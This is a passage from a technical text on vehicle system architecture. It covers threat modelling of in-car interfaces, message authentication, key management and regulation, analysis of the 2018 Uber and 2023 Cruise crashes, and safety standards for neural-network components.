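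In the example car, I5, I6 and I7 each need a boundary line, and so does I4, because the gateway handles traffic from all of them. Analysts can then check each boundary with *STRIDE*, a Microsoft checklist named after the initials of six threat categories. The table applies STRIDE to I5, from the telematics unit to the gateway, and I6, from the diagnostic port to the gateway.

| Threat | Property at stake | I5 | I6 |
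|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger's server poses as the manufacturer's | A device poses as an authorised workshop tool |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters a software update on its way to the car | Someone changes a calibration value for the brakes |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | No record shows which server ordered an update | A workshop denies having changed a setting, and the car has no log |
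| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The car's location leaks | A device reads out software or keys |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of traffic keeps an urgent update from arriving | A device floods the gateway and delays other messages |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | The telematics unit, which should only deliver updates, sends commands to the driving computer | A session meant for reading fault codes gains the right to install software |

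The two disclosure threats concern data leaving the car, but the interface table for the example car lists only the direction in which traffic could influence braking. An analyst using only that table would have no data flow to assign them to. Analysts should therefore examine each direction separately.

STRIDE also has little to do with driving. Huang, Poskitt and Shar (2024), in *ACTISM*, argue that it centres on data flows and information security, so that analysts often overlook what a breach does to the vehicle's functions. They ran a Microsoft tool that generates STRIDE threats on a diagram of an infotainment system. The output was somewhat generic, and they estimate that an expert needed about 30 minutes to fit it to the system. Ebrahimi and colleagues object that such methods list isolated threats without connecting them into attack paths. Both criticisms fit the table above, where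 "sends commands to the driving computer" looks no worse than a missing log until someone follows the path over I4 and I3 to the brakes. (Researchers have also run experiments on whether diagrams help analysts at all.)

### A record for each crossing

Marking a boundary does not show whether its check is adequate. For example, a manufacturer signs a software update with a private key, and the car verifies the signature with the matching public key. Successful verification establishes some facts about the file, but the car's designers may be counting on others. It helps to write down, for every crossing, which facts the check establishes and which the designers are counting on.

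| Crossing | What crosses | Check | What a pass proves | What the receiver still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I5 | A software update | Digital signature | The file has not changed since someone signed it with the manufacturer's key | Nobody altered the software before signing, and it suits this car |
| I6 | A request to change a setting | Proof that the tool has a secret key | The tool has access to the key | The person using it may make this change, and the car is parked |
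| I4 | A setting for the braking program | Format and range | The value lies within its permitted range | The value came from an authorised source |
| I3 | A braking request | Authentication tag and counter | The sender had access to the key, and the message is new and unaltered | Nobody has compromised the driving computer, and there really is a pedestrian |

The right-hand column is the one that interface descriptions most often omit, and it is the most useful to a reviewer. Each entry in it needs another control, a test or an explicit decision to accept the risk.

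Kim, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps*, studied 75 publicly reported attacks from 2014 to 2025 in which a check at a trust boundary worked correctly and the attacker got through anyway. They had started with 81 and dropped six in which the check was missing or broken. They then recorded which properties the receiver needed but the check had left unproven:

- *Identity* (64 incidents): whether the person or system behind the message is the one the receiver means to trust. At I6, a thief might use a genuine workshop tool.
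- *Spatial* (62): whether the message and its effects stay where they should. A request meant for the infotainment unit might reach the brake controller.
- *Temporal* (40): whether something true at the time of the check is still true at the time of use. A session that a mechanic opened in the workshop might stay open after the car drives off.
- *Interpretation* (59): whether the receiver will do only what its designers intended with the data. A program might treat part of a settings file as a command.

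Of the 75 incidents, 19 involved one or two of these gaps and 56 involved three or all four, so repairing the most obvious gap would often have left others open.

In their formal definition, A is the thing that crosses the trust boundary, Φ(A) is the set of facts that a passed check establishes about it, and R(A) is the set of security requirements that the receiving side places on it. A gap exists when Φ(A) ⊭ R(A), meaning the facts do not logically guarantee the requirements. For the update on I5, Φ(A) includes "unchanged since signing" and R(A) includes "built from the source code that the engineers approved". A file that someone altered before signing satisfies Φ(A) but violates R(A).

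In 2020, attackers changed a product of SolarWinds, a maker of network-monitoring software, while the company's own systems were building it. The company signed the result, and about 18,000 organisations installed it. Checking the signature more carefully would not have helped them. Kim and colleagues place the missing control at the build, where an independent rebuild from the source code would have produced a file different from the signed one. For the example car, the control that closes this gap at I5 belongs in the manufacturer's or supplier's build system, which a drawing of the vehicle normally leaves out.

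The incidents that Kim and colleagues count come from general computing, such as Windows, cloud services and office software, and none of the platforms they name is a car. Every case is a successful attack that got past a working check, so the figures cannot show how often a working check leaves a dangerous gap. Public reports may also make some gaps easier to see than others. A person has to work out R(A) to find gaps using the definition, and Kim and colleagues accept that two architects may reach different answers. They have applied the method only to past attacks and have not measured whether it helps a team designing a new system. The record is still worth keeping because it takes little effort and exposes assumptions that somebody can then test.

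### Message authentication on I3

A checksum does not stop a forger, so I3 also needs *message authentication*, in which the driving computer and the brake controller share a secret key. The driving computer computes a short tag from the message, a counter and the key. The brake controller repeats the calculation and discards the message if the tags differ. AUTOSAR's specification for this is Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC).

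Without the counter, an attacker could record a genuine braking request and resend it with its valid tag. The 4-bit counter in AUTOSAR's Profile 1 would be too short because its values soon repeat.

If the tag is 24 bits long, it has 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible values, so an attacker guessing at random without the key would get about one forged message in 16.8 million past the check. I3 carries 50 messages a second, so at one guess per message the attacker would need about 336,000 seconds on average, or nearly four days, and would have roughly a 1% chance of success within an hour. A single success would also achieve little, because the next genuine message arrives within 20 ms and cancels the request, unless the brake controller is designed to hold requests it has accepted.

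The interface description should state what the brake controller does after repeated invalid authentication tags. If it ignores them, an attacker can keep guessing. If it stops accepting messages from the driving computer after, for example, ten invalid tags, the attacker has almost no chance of guessing a valid one, but anyone who can write to the cable can disable emergency braking by sending them. Losing emergency braking may be the better outcome, because the driver's pedal would still work, but someone responsible for safety has to make that choice.

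Computing and checking the tags also takes time. Dantas and colleagues suggest asking whether a new security control violates a safety assumption, such as the delay on a connection. On I3, engineers need to count the time spent on tags in the brake-release budget, which the delay from a hidden queue had already exceeded.

None of this helps if the attacker controls the driving computer. Many automotive chips keep their keys in a *hardware security module*, an isolated part of the chip that performs the cryptography. Medam and Bruce (2026) explain in *Automotive HSMs* that the module is meant to protect the keys even when an attacker has full control of the main processor. But the attacker may not need the keys, because the main processor can send the module a forged braking request and receive a valid tag, unless the module applies some further rule. The brake controller would then accept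 the request even though the road is empty.

A valid tag is evidence about the sender but gives no information about the road. To check the road, the brake controller needs a source of information that the driving computer does not control. The monitor program described for ASIL decomposition would provide this if engineers moved it to the brake controller and gave it its own link to the radar. An attacker in the driving computer would then have to deceive the radar as well. Another trust boundary runs through the chip, between the main processor and the security module, and the description of the driving computer should show it.

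### Ports that diagrams leave out

Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on automotive components, from 2008 to 2025. Seven used a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four targeted a cryptographic calculation (one did both). These counts suggest looking at those mechanisms first, but they do not show how common each kind of attack is, because Breier and Hou chose the ten themselves and all ten succeeded.

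A debug port is a connection on the circuit board through which developers read memory and control a program during development. Debug ports are easy to leave off a data flow diagram because no data pass through them in normal use. Huang and colleagues found that an earlier automotive diagram similarly left out physical access altogether, perhaps because its designers did not regard opening a box as a flow of data. The interface table for the example car lists eight connections but also omits the debug ports on the driving computer, gateway and brake controller.

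The ratings can then hide the omission. Breier and Hou analysed a representative gateway with an unlocked debug port that exposed a secret key shared by every car of that type. The two methods that treat all physical attacks alike gave this attack path a risk value of 1, while Breier and Hou's own rules gave it 4. In their experience, organisations commonly act on values of 3 or more, so one that relied on either of the two methods would have left the port open.

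One recommendation is to establish three facts for every control unit, whatever its risk rating: which secret keys it holds and whether other cars share them; which decisions it makes about start-up, updates and access, and which other controls depend on those decisions; and whether its debug and programming ports are closed in the production version. Somebody has to check the ports on each production variant. All three facts belong in the architecture description. They also affect the order of work, because paying a laboratory to attack the security module is pointless while anyone can read the same key through an open port.

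Functional safety measures do not fill this gap. Some chips certified for ASIL D run the same program on two processor cores and compare the results, which catches many random faults. Breier and Hou cite experiments in which deliberate fault injection still worked against such chips.

### Who holds the keys

A manufacturer usually buys a control unit from a supplier, which buys the chip from a semiconductor company. Medam and Bruce report that companies typically load keys into the security module during manufacture or soon after, and mark them so that nobody can copy them out. Because the module has little memory and a fixed number of places for keys, the manufacturer and its suppliers have to agree on which keys go in, who creates them and how the keys depend on one another.

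A drawing that labels the gateway "hardware security module" does not show who controls its keys, start-up software or debug port. The chip maker might keep a way to reopen the debug port for fault analysis, the supplier might sign the start-up software, and the manufacturer might hold the keys for messages between units. Each company could then undermine a control that appears on the drawing as the manufacturer's own. The interface description should name who creates, loads, replaces and can revoke each key.

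It should also state whether the key is unique to one car. The shared key in Breier and Hou's gateway authorised diagnostic access, so the key from one scrapped unit could have given access to every car of that type. Their remedy was to replace the secret in the car with certificates. A workshop tool then proves its identity with its own private key, and the car needs only a public key, which is harmless if it leaks. Messages such as those on I3 still need a secret in the car, but if each car has a different secret, a stolen one works only on the car it came from.

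Manufacturers depend on their suppliers for evidence too. Breier and Hou do not accept a statement that a chip contains countermeasures as evidence, because published tests have found some that did not work. They ask for a summary of an evaluation that covers the calculation and configuration in use. If the possible damage is major or severe, and either a key is shared across a fleet or the attack would defeat a check that other controls rely on, they ask for test results that the manufacturer can review. The cybersecurity interface agreement with the supplier is the place to request this evidence, preferably before the manufacturer chooses the chip.

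### What approval authorities check

Two UN regulations from 2020 made much of this a condition of sale. *UN Regulation No. 155* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, current text 2025) covers cybersecurity, and No. 156 covers software updates. No. 155 has been compulsory for all newly registered cars in the EU since 7 July 2024 (Medam, 2026, *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs*).

A manufacturer applying under No. 155 first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management, valid for up to three years. Its application for a vehicle type must describe the systems relevant to security, their components, their interactions with other systems in the car and the external interfaces, and include a schematic drawing. The manufacturer must also assess risks for the individual elements, for the interactions between them and for interactions with external systems. The definition of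 a "vehicle type" includes the essential aspects of the electronic architecture and external interfaces, so a manufacturer that redesigns them may need a new approval.

The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle to confirm that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. It tests by sampling and focuses on the risks that the manufacturer's assessment rated high, but it may test others. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not supplied enough information.

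This arrangement depends on sound feasibility ratings. If the chosen method rates every physical attack as very low, the open debug port is unlikely to be in the sample. UNECE partly guards against this by requiring every manufacturer to consider a list of threats, including leftover debug ports and ways to bypass network separation. A careful authority could compare that list with the risk assessment and ask why a listed threat scored so low. It would have more trouble catching an interface that appears in neither the drawing nor the list.

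According to Medam, Regulation No. 156 requires an auditable register of the software behind each identification number that the manufacturer assigns. A reviewer can use the register to check whether the software in a given car is the software that the security tests covered.

### Servers, chargers and dongles

The drawing of the example car stops at the telematics unit, but the car also trusts the systems that send it messages. UNECE's list of threats begins with those to back-end servers, including abuse of access by the manufacturer's own staff. The record for I5 should therefore name the server functions that can start an update or change a setting, and who may use them.

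Other products lie outside the manufacturer's control. Medam classified 75 vehicle-related products, such as chargers, phone apps and trackers, by which EU rules apply to them. On his main reading, 47 fell under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, rather than the rules for vehicles. Of these, 28 could exchange data with a vehicle or act on it, but no vehicle manufacturer's risk assessment covered their makers. If authorities read the definition of a vehicle component more broadly, 22 aftermarket devices would fall under neither set of rules. Medam drew the products from public lists of vulnerabilities and contest targets, so the proportions do not describe the market, and the legal readings are his own.

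Medam found no provision that obliges the maker of such a product to tell a vehicle manufacturer about a weakness. Since 11 September 2026, makers covered by the Act have had to warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The vehicle manufacturer does not receive that warning and has to find the information in public sources unless a contract provides for it. Medam cites a study of 77 dongles (small devices that plug into the diagnostic port) on the US market, in which researchers could find no contact for the makers of 30.

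One of his cases is a MiCODUS GPS tracker that can cut off a car's fuel remotely. The US cybersecurity agency warned in July 2022 that the tracker had a master password written into its software. Researchers had been trying to reach MiCODUS since September 2021. No public record shows that any vehicle manufacturer had the tracker in its inventory, so a general warning might not have reached the people assessing the cars.

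In the example car, an owner might plug an insurer's dongle with its own modem into the diagnostic port. The interface table lists I6, the interface at that port, as carrying commands from workshop tools, and the analysts may have rated attacks there as difficult because the attacker has to be in the car. The dongle could let a stranger reach I6 over the mobile network, as they could I5. The manufacturer cannot list every dongle, but it can design the gateway to treat anything on the port as untrusted and to refuse software installation and changes to brake settings while the car is moving. The record for I6 should list those rules as checks, with a test for each.

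## Automated driving crashes of 2018 and 2023: showing which component commands the vehicle

A car can also harm someone when every part works and nobody is attacking it, as two crashes of computer-driven cars showed. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a test car had three possible sources of a braking command, and none of them braked before the impact. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless taxi stopped after a collision, then set off again with a woman underneath it. To explain either outcome, a reviewer needs to know how the components are connected, which of them can command the vehicle and under what conditions, and which command takes priority when two conflict.

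### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test its own driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a main road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a timeline from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

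| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detected her by radar and labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Detected her by lidar, a laser scanner, and labelled her an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Labelled her a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would ride along the next lane |
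| 1.5 | 43.8 | Labelled her an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Labelled her a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and began to withhold braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Stopped withholding, sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Gave up control as the operator turned the steering wheel |

The car was losing speed only because its route included a right turn ahead.

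The software used the labels to predict movement. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, and treated an unknown object as stationary. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the label changed, so it kept treating the woman as a new object while she walked steadily towards the car's lane for several seconds. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's operator training did cover such people, although another part of the company had left them out of the specification.

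Uber deliberately delayed emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second. If braking within those limits could still prevent a collision after that second, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, and did not brake hard just to soften the impact. The delay tended to rule out preventing a collision within the limits, because a car that already needs more braking than they allow will need even more a second later, unless the person has moved or the alarm was false. At 43 mph the car covers about 19 metres in that second.

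The limit on how quickly braking could build up was at least as restrictive. At 5 m/s³, the car needs 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Even without the delay, the car could not have reached its permitted maximum. An interface description that gave only the 7 m/s² figure would have made the braking look much stronger than it was.

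The second possible source of braking was the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car would have avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so this is a favourable estimate. Track tests by Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, lend it some support. A standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

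The third was the operator in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds until about one second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start reacting in time. But the software gave no alert when it began to withhold braking, and its first alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

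Uber and Volvo already knew about the missing priority rule, so an interface description would have added nothing on that point. By listing the three sources together, it could have shown a reviewer that in an emergency the software waited, Volvo's braking was off, and avoiding a crash depended on one person who received no warning. A description of the link between labelling and prediction could also have exposed the loss of history. Testing would still have been needed to find out how often the label would change for a woman with a bicycle at night.

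By December 2018, Uber had changed its radars' frequency, kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, agreed on a priority rule with Volvo and removed the one-second delay. It had also raised the braking build-up limit to 20 m/s³, which cut the time to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s² to 0.35 seconds.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise commissioned a report from a law firm and a technical analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from these documents. Philip Koopman, who also testified in the Toyota trial, warns that the technical analysis is heavily redacted, and recommends assuming that both documents show Cruise in the most favourable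 light.

The taxi's software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute, but lost track of her about a second after the Nissan hit her. She entered the taxi's lane about 21 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Braking at that moment would have avoided hitting her, but the software sent its braking command only 0.25 seconds before impact. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.8 seconds after the first contact.

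The collision detection system wrongly identified a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over to clear the traffic lane about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped. It dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Remote assistance contractors in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already moving.

The taxi stopped because a wheel spun against the woman's legs and the software switched to a degraded mode. Otherwise it might have driven up to 100 feet. Exponent's analysis describes this mode as triggering an "immediate stop", but Koopman points to another passage in which the mode slows the car gradually. The taxi took another three seconds to come to rest. An engineer who relied on the "immediate stop" label when designing a neighbouring part would have expected the car to stop sooner than it did. An interface description with a stopping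 time would have prevented that mistake.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to the *ODI Resume* (2025), NHTSA's closing summary of its investigation, Cruise said the collision subsystem could make the car try to pull over when it should stay still after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. Cruise, which has since ceased operations, said the updated software would have kept the taxi stationary.

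A description of the link between collision detection and the planner could have exposed the most serious weakness, which was that one subsystem's inference about a collision was enough to set the car moving again. The software did not need to account for the pedestrian it had just lost track of, and it did not wait for the remote staff. A drawing of the sensors' fields of view might also have shown that the car's body hid the area just in front of the bumper, which would have given a reviewer reason to doubt any conclusion about what the car had hit. A mapping error also helped to set the car moving, and no description would have predicted that error.

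Reviewers also have to take such a scenario seriously. After the crash, some Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian in these circumstances.

### What to record about commands

The crashes show that an interface description needs five kinds of entry that a list of signals and units does not contain. The table gives invented examples of each for the brakes of the example car.

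| Content | Entry for the example car |
|---|---|
| Every source of a command | The driver's pedal; the driving computer over I3; the brake controller's own stability function; a workshop tool, by way of I6, I4 and the driving computer |
| Priority | The brake controller follows the stronger of the pedal and I3 requests; a hard press on the accelerator cancels the I3 request |
| Conditions that inhibit a control | Emergency braking is off below 5 km/h, while the camera is blocked and during a workshop brake test |
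| Handover | The driving computer warns the driver as soon as emergency braking becomes unavailable |
| Assumed state of the other side | When the brake controller reports "driver braking" over I8, the driving computer treats the driver as being in control |

Each entry records a choice that someone could contest. If pressing the accelerator cancels automatic braking, a driver who presses the wrong pedal in a panic switches off the protection. If it does not, the driver cannot override the car when it brakes for an obstacle that is not there. The engineers have to decide which risk is worse and should record who made the decision.

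Reviewers should read the inhibiting conditions for all the sources together and look for any situation in which every source is off, waiting or relying on another. This review should include sensors. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the close-range cameras and ultrasonic sensors on Uber's car were not in use at the time of the crash. They probably would not have saved the woman, because the ultrasonic sensors reached only 5 metres, but a drawing that showed them as working would have been wrong.

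Interfaces with people also rest on assumptions about the other side. In San Francisco, the remote staff saw the taxi pulling over, and one of them had seen the woman thrown onto its bonnet. According to the lawyers' report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the first company-wide message about the dragging came at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash.

### STPA: drawing who controls what

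System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way to find dangerous commands before a crash does. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it, and she and John Thomas published a handbook on it in 2018. The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw a *control structure*, a diagram of who commands whom and what information comes back. For the brakes of the example car it looks like this:

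| Controller | What it commands | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Pedal pressure to the brake controller | View of the road, dashboard warnings, the feel of the car |
| Driving computer | Braking requests to the brake controller over I3 | Images and distances over I1 and I2; speed and brake status over I8 |
| Brake controller | Pressure in the brakes | Wheel speeds and brake pressure |

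Each controller also has a *process model*, its picture of the state of what it controls. For the driver this is a belief, and for the driving computer it is a set of stored values. Many accidents happen because this picture is wrong, even though every component works as designed.

Next, the analysts ask when each command would be hazardous. STPA gives four possibilities: the controller does not give the command; it gives the command; it gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or it stops too soon or continues too long. Each hazardous case is an *unsafe control action*. The analysts then work out how each could happen and write requirements to prevent it. Two of the requirements for I3 come directly from the invented entries above.

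It is unsafe for the driving computer not to request hard braking when a pedestrian is in the car's path, a collision is imminent and the driver is not braking hard enough to avoid it. This could happen if the brake controller reports "driver braking" at the lightest touch of the pedal. The software would then treat a driver whose foot is resting on the pedal as having taken over, and leave the braking to someone who may not have seen the pedestrian. The remedy is for the computer to withhold the request only when the deceleration reported over I8 is enough to avoid the collision.

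The driving computer stops requesting braking too soon, while a pedestrian may still be under the car or directly in front of it. The entry that switches emergency braking off below 5 km/h would cause this, because the request ends as the car slows almost to a halt, and a car with an automatic gearbox then creeps forward. The remedy is to hold the brakes after an emergency stop until the driver deliberately releases them.

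That second remedy conflicts with the earlier requirement that the brakes release if the driving computer fails. At motorway speed, releasing the brakes helps protect the car from being hit from behind, but at a standstill it could let the car move over somebody. The record for I3 therefore needs both rules and the speed at which one replaces the other. Engineers who analyse faults and those who analyse the emergency stop could each do their work correctly and never notice the conflict.

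STPA does not estimate how likely any of this is. Like a TARA, it also misses whatever the drawing leaves out.

### ISO 21448: harm without a fault

Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure on the night of the crash, and Exponent identified no hardware or software failure in Cruise's taxi. ISO 26262, which addresses malfunctions, is therefore of little help here. Koopman concludes that engineers must also account for *functional insufficiencies*, a term from ISO 21448. ISO published that standard as a preliminary specification in 2019, after the Tempe crash, and in full in 2022. It covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as designed but can still cause harm.

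An insufficiency can be in the specification or the performance. Uber's specification left out people crossing away from a crosswalk, and its software was poor at labelling a person with a bicycle. A *triggering condition* is the circumstance that turns an insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. In San Francisco, the triggering condition was a person low on the ground, close to the bumper and largely out of the lidar's view. The standard also covers misuse that designers can reasonably foresee. Uber could foresee an operator using a phone, since it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

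ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For known hazardous situations, engineers improve the sensors or software, restrict where the system may operate, or give the driver a better warning, and then test the result. Unknown ones can be hard to find even with extensive driving. Uber's cars had driven the route where the crash happened about 50,000 times, and the software still had the weakness.

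ISO 21448 adds to an architecture description the known limits of each part and the measures that compensate for them. The entry for collision detection in Cruise's taxi might read "unreliable for contact below bumper height; the planner must not move the car on this signal alone".

### A complex planner and a simple checker

One widely proposed measure is to pair the complex program that plans the car's driving with a much simpler program that checks its commands. If a command breaks one of a few fixed safety rules, the checker blocks it or starts a safe response of its own. The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the general idea in 2001, with a simple controller standing by to take over from a complex one. The monitor program in the example car, which blocks hard braking unless the radar reports an object ahead, is a checker. (A monitor for unfamiliar inputs, such as SMIRK's second model,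 judges the image and leaves the command alone.)

The best argument for a checker is that engineers can verify it. Nobody can show that a large neural network will never make a dangerous request, but a small program with a few explicit rules can be verified by testing and sometimes by mathematical proof. ISO 26262 permits the checker to carry the whole ASIL D grade and the planner none, provided the two are sufficiently independent. Because this argument does not depend on how the planner works, developers also put checkers around end-to-end driving models.

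The 2018 Tempe crash provides the best evidence. Volvo's emergency braking had its own sensors and software, so Uber's changing labels for the pedestrian would not have affected it. In Volvo's simulation, it acted 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, and it did not have the one-second delay built into Uber's software.

The Tempe crash also shows that a checker may need to issue commands as well as block them. Uber's planner failed to brake, so a checker that could only block commands would have had nothing to block. In San Francisco, blocking the pull-over would have been enough. The example car's monitor can only block commands, so it guards against ghost braking but cannot brake for a pedestrian the planner has missed. The control structure should therefore show whether a checker can issue commands or only block them.

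One objection is that components may share sensors, as the example car's monitor and fusion program share a radar. If Cruise had added a program to check the same lidar data for people in the way, that program might well have approved the pull-over. Separate sensors help, but they cost money and can interfere with each other, as the two sets of radars on Uber's car might have done.

*False braking* is harder to dismiss. A checker that tests the situation ten times a second and wrongly triggers hard braking once in a million tests would do so about once every 28 hours of driving, or roughly once a month for someone who drives an hour a day. Uber added its one-second delay because it feared such false alarms. In December 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into reports that Cruise's vehicles braked inappropriately hard or became immobilised, and noted that both can increase the risk of a crash.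 Uber reported no increase in false hard braking after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, which is weak evidence about a car travelling at 45 mph.

The limits are also hard to specify. For example, a rule might require the car to always be able to stop for a pedestrian who steps off the kerb. If she stands one metre from the car's path and walks at 1.5 m/s, she reaches it in 0.67 seconds. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² after a half-second reaction, it needs 0.5v + v²/16 metres to stop from a speed of v m/s. For the car to be safe wherever it is when she sets off, this distance must be no more than the 0.67v metres it covers before she reaches its path. That gives v ≤ 2.7 m/s, or about 10 km/h. No manufacturer could sell a car that slowed to 10 km/h for everyone standing at a kerb. Engineers therefore have to assume that most people will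 stay where they are, and deciding who might not takes the kind of judgement that made the planner complex.

Rules for what to do after a collision look easier. A rule that the car must stay still until a person confirms it is safe to move would have prevented the woman in San Francisco from being dragged, though it would occasionally block a road. Even this rule needs an exception for a car that stops on a railway crossing.

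A checker also has to work across the planner's whole operating range. Uber tested at up to 45 mph, but the Volvo system's pedestrian function worked only up to 43 mph, so it would not have covered the fastest part of the test programme even if switched on. A checker that can brake also issues commands, which raises the question of which system's commands take priority. Uber and Volvo had avoided that question by switching one system off. Their eventual priority rule depends on the circumstances, so a reviewer would need the full list of those circumstances and a test for each.

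## Neural networks as components, from 2020: stating what inputs and outputs mean

A priority rule determines which of two braking requests the brake controller follows, but it does not help if the driving computer has misclassified a traffic cone as a pedestrian. Suppose the network in the example car sends the fusion program six values for each object it detects. For the cone, it sends four values for the corners of a box in the image, the code for "pedestrian" and a confidence of 0.97. Although the classification is wrong, the message meets the signal list's requirements for the length, range, unit and rate of each value. The network also ran without a fault, the checksum matches and the message arrived on time.

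Input errors can be just as hard to notice. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, usually for red, green and blue. If the camera sends them in the order blue, green, red, the image still has the right size and every number is in range, but the colours no longer match those in the training images. The network will probably still detect many pedestrians, so nobody may notice that it misses more of them than it did in the laboratory.

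The mechanisms of ISO 26262 detect departures from specified behaviour, but nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. In 2020 Gauerhof and colleagues published safety requirements for a network that detects pedestrians at crossings, and Borg and colleagues adapted many of them for SMIRK, the simulated braking system. In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers systematic errors, random hardware errors and what ISO calls "output insufficiencies", such as the message about the cone.

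### Where the AI system begins and ends

According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the trained models in it, while ISO 26262 still covers the ordinary programs, including those inside the AI system that prepare a model's input or process its output.

| Part of the example car | Place in the architecture | Document that applies |
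|---|---|---|
| Program that resizes camera images | Inside the AI system, not a model | ISO 26262 |
| Pedestrian detector | Trained model | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Program that turns the network's raw output into boxes | Inside the AI system, not a model | ISO 26262 |
| Fusion and decision programs, brake controller | Outside the AI system | ISO 26262 |

ISO 21448 also applies, because the function depends on complex sensors. The swapped colours could go undetected between the first two rows, because the resizing program meets its specification and the detector does well on its test images. Only a description of the link between them would reveal the mistake.

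The German car industry association VDA added machine-learning processes, including one for architecture, to version 4.0 (2023) of Automotive SPICE, a model that car makers use to assess their suppliers' development processes. Under the architecture process, engineers should document the model with its pre-processing, post-processing and hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. They should also define the interfaces of each element, limit the computing resources it may use in training and in the car, and trace the elements to requirements. An assessor rates how well the supplier carries out this process, so a good rating is not evidence that the network detects pedestrians.

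### Requirements go down, weaknesses go up

Under ISO/PAS 8800, the engineers of the surrounding system give the AI developers safety requirements. The developers refine these into AI safety requirements and allocate them to components. They must trace each AI safety requirement to an external requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of wrong outputs. They also choose measures to meet the requirements, in the architecture, such as a second model that checks the first, or in development, such as better training data. They must then argue that the measures are effective in combination.

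The developers must also report back where the AI system falls short of its requirements, or meets them in only part of its input space. They must document the known insufficiencies in a list, with the conditions in which each occurs. The engineers of the surrounding system can then restrict where the function operates or add another kind of sensor.

Another possible response is to add a monitor. Skoglund and colleagues studied a network that estimates a car battery's remaining charge. A simple program beside it checks voltage and temperature and blocks estimates that could lead to dangerous overheating. They caution that such a monitor relieves the network of safety requirements only if it can intervene in every type of network failure. Theirs cannot, so the network's own tests have to cover faults such as an estimate that sticks at a plausible value. Pedestrian detection is harder to monitor,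 because no simple measurement shows whether an object is a person.

### A worked example with traffic signs

Hawkins (2025) writes the documents that ISO/PAS 8800 requires for a network that recognises road signs for an automated car. BSI, the British standards body, published the work in January 2025 as *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*.

Hawkins calls the road conditions in an input space *semantic* and the data formats *syntactic*, and the example shows why a description needs both. The car is meant for British roads, but the roughly 52,000 images came from German ones. The images matched syntactically because they had the same resolution as the car's camera, but some showed signs that do not exist in Britain, and the developers had to find and remove those images.

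A pre-processing program normalises the light level, removes noise and resizes each image. It may also reject images that are too dark or too noisy, or that suggest a damaged camera, so that the network's inputs have certain known properties. A rejection could trigger a safe state in the surrounding system, but only if the interface has a separate value for "no valid image". If the AI system sends an empty list both when it rejects an image and when it finds no traffic sign, the receiving program will treat a broken camera as a road without signs.

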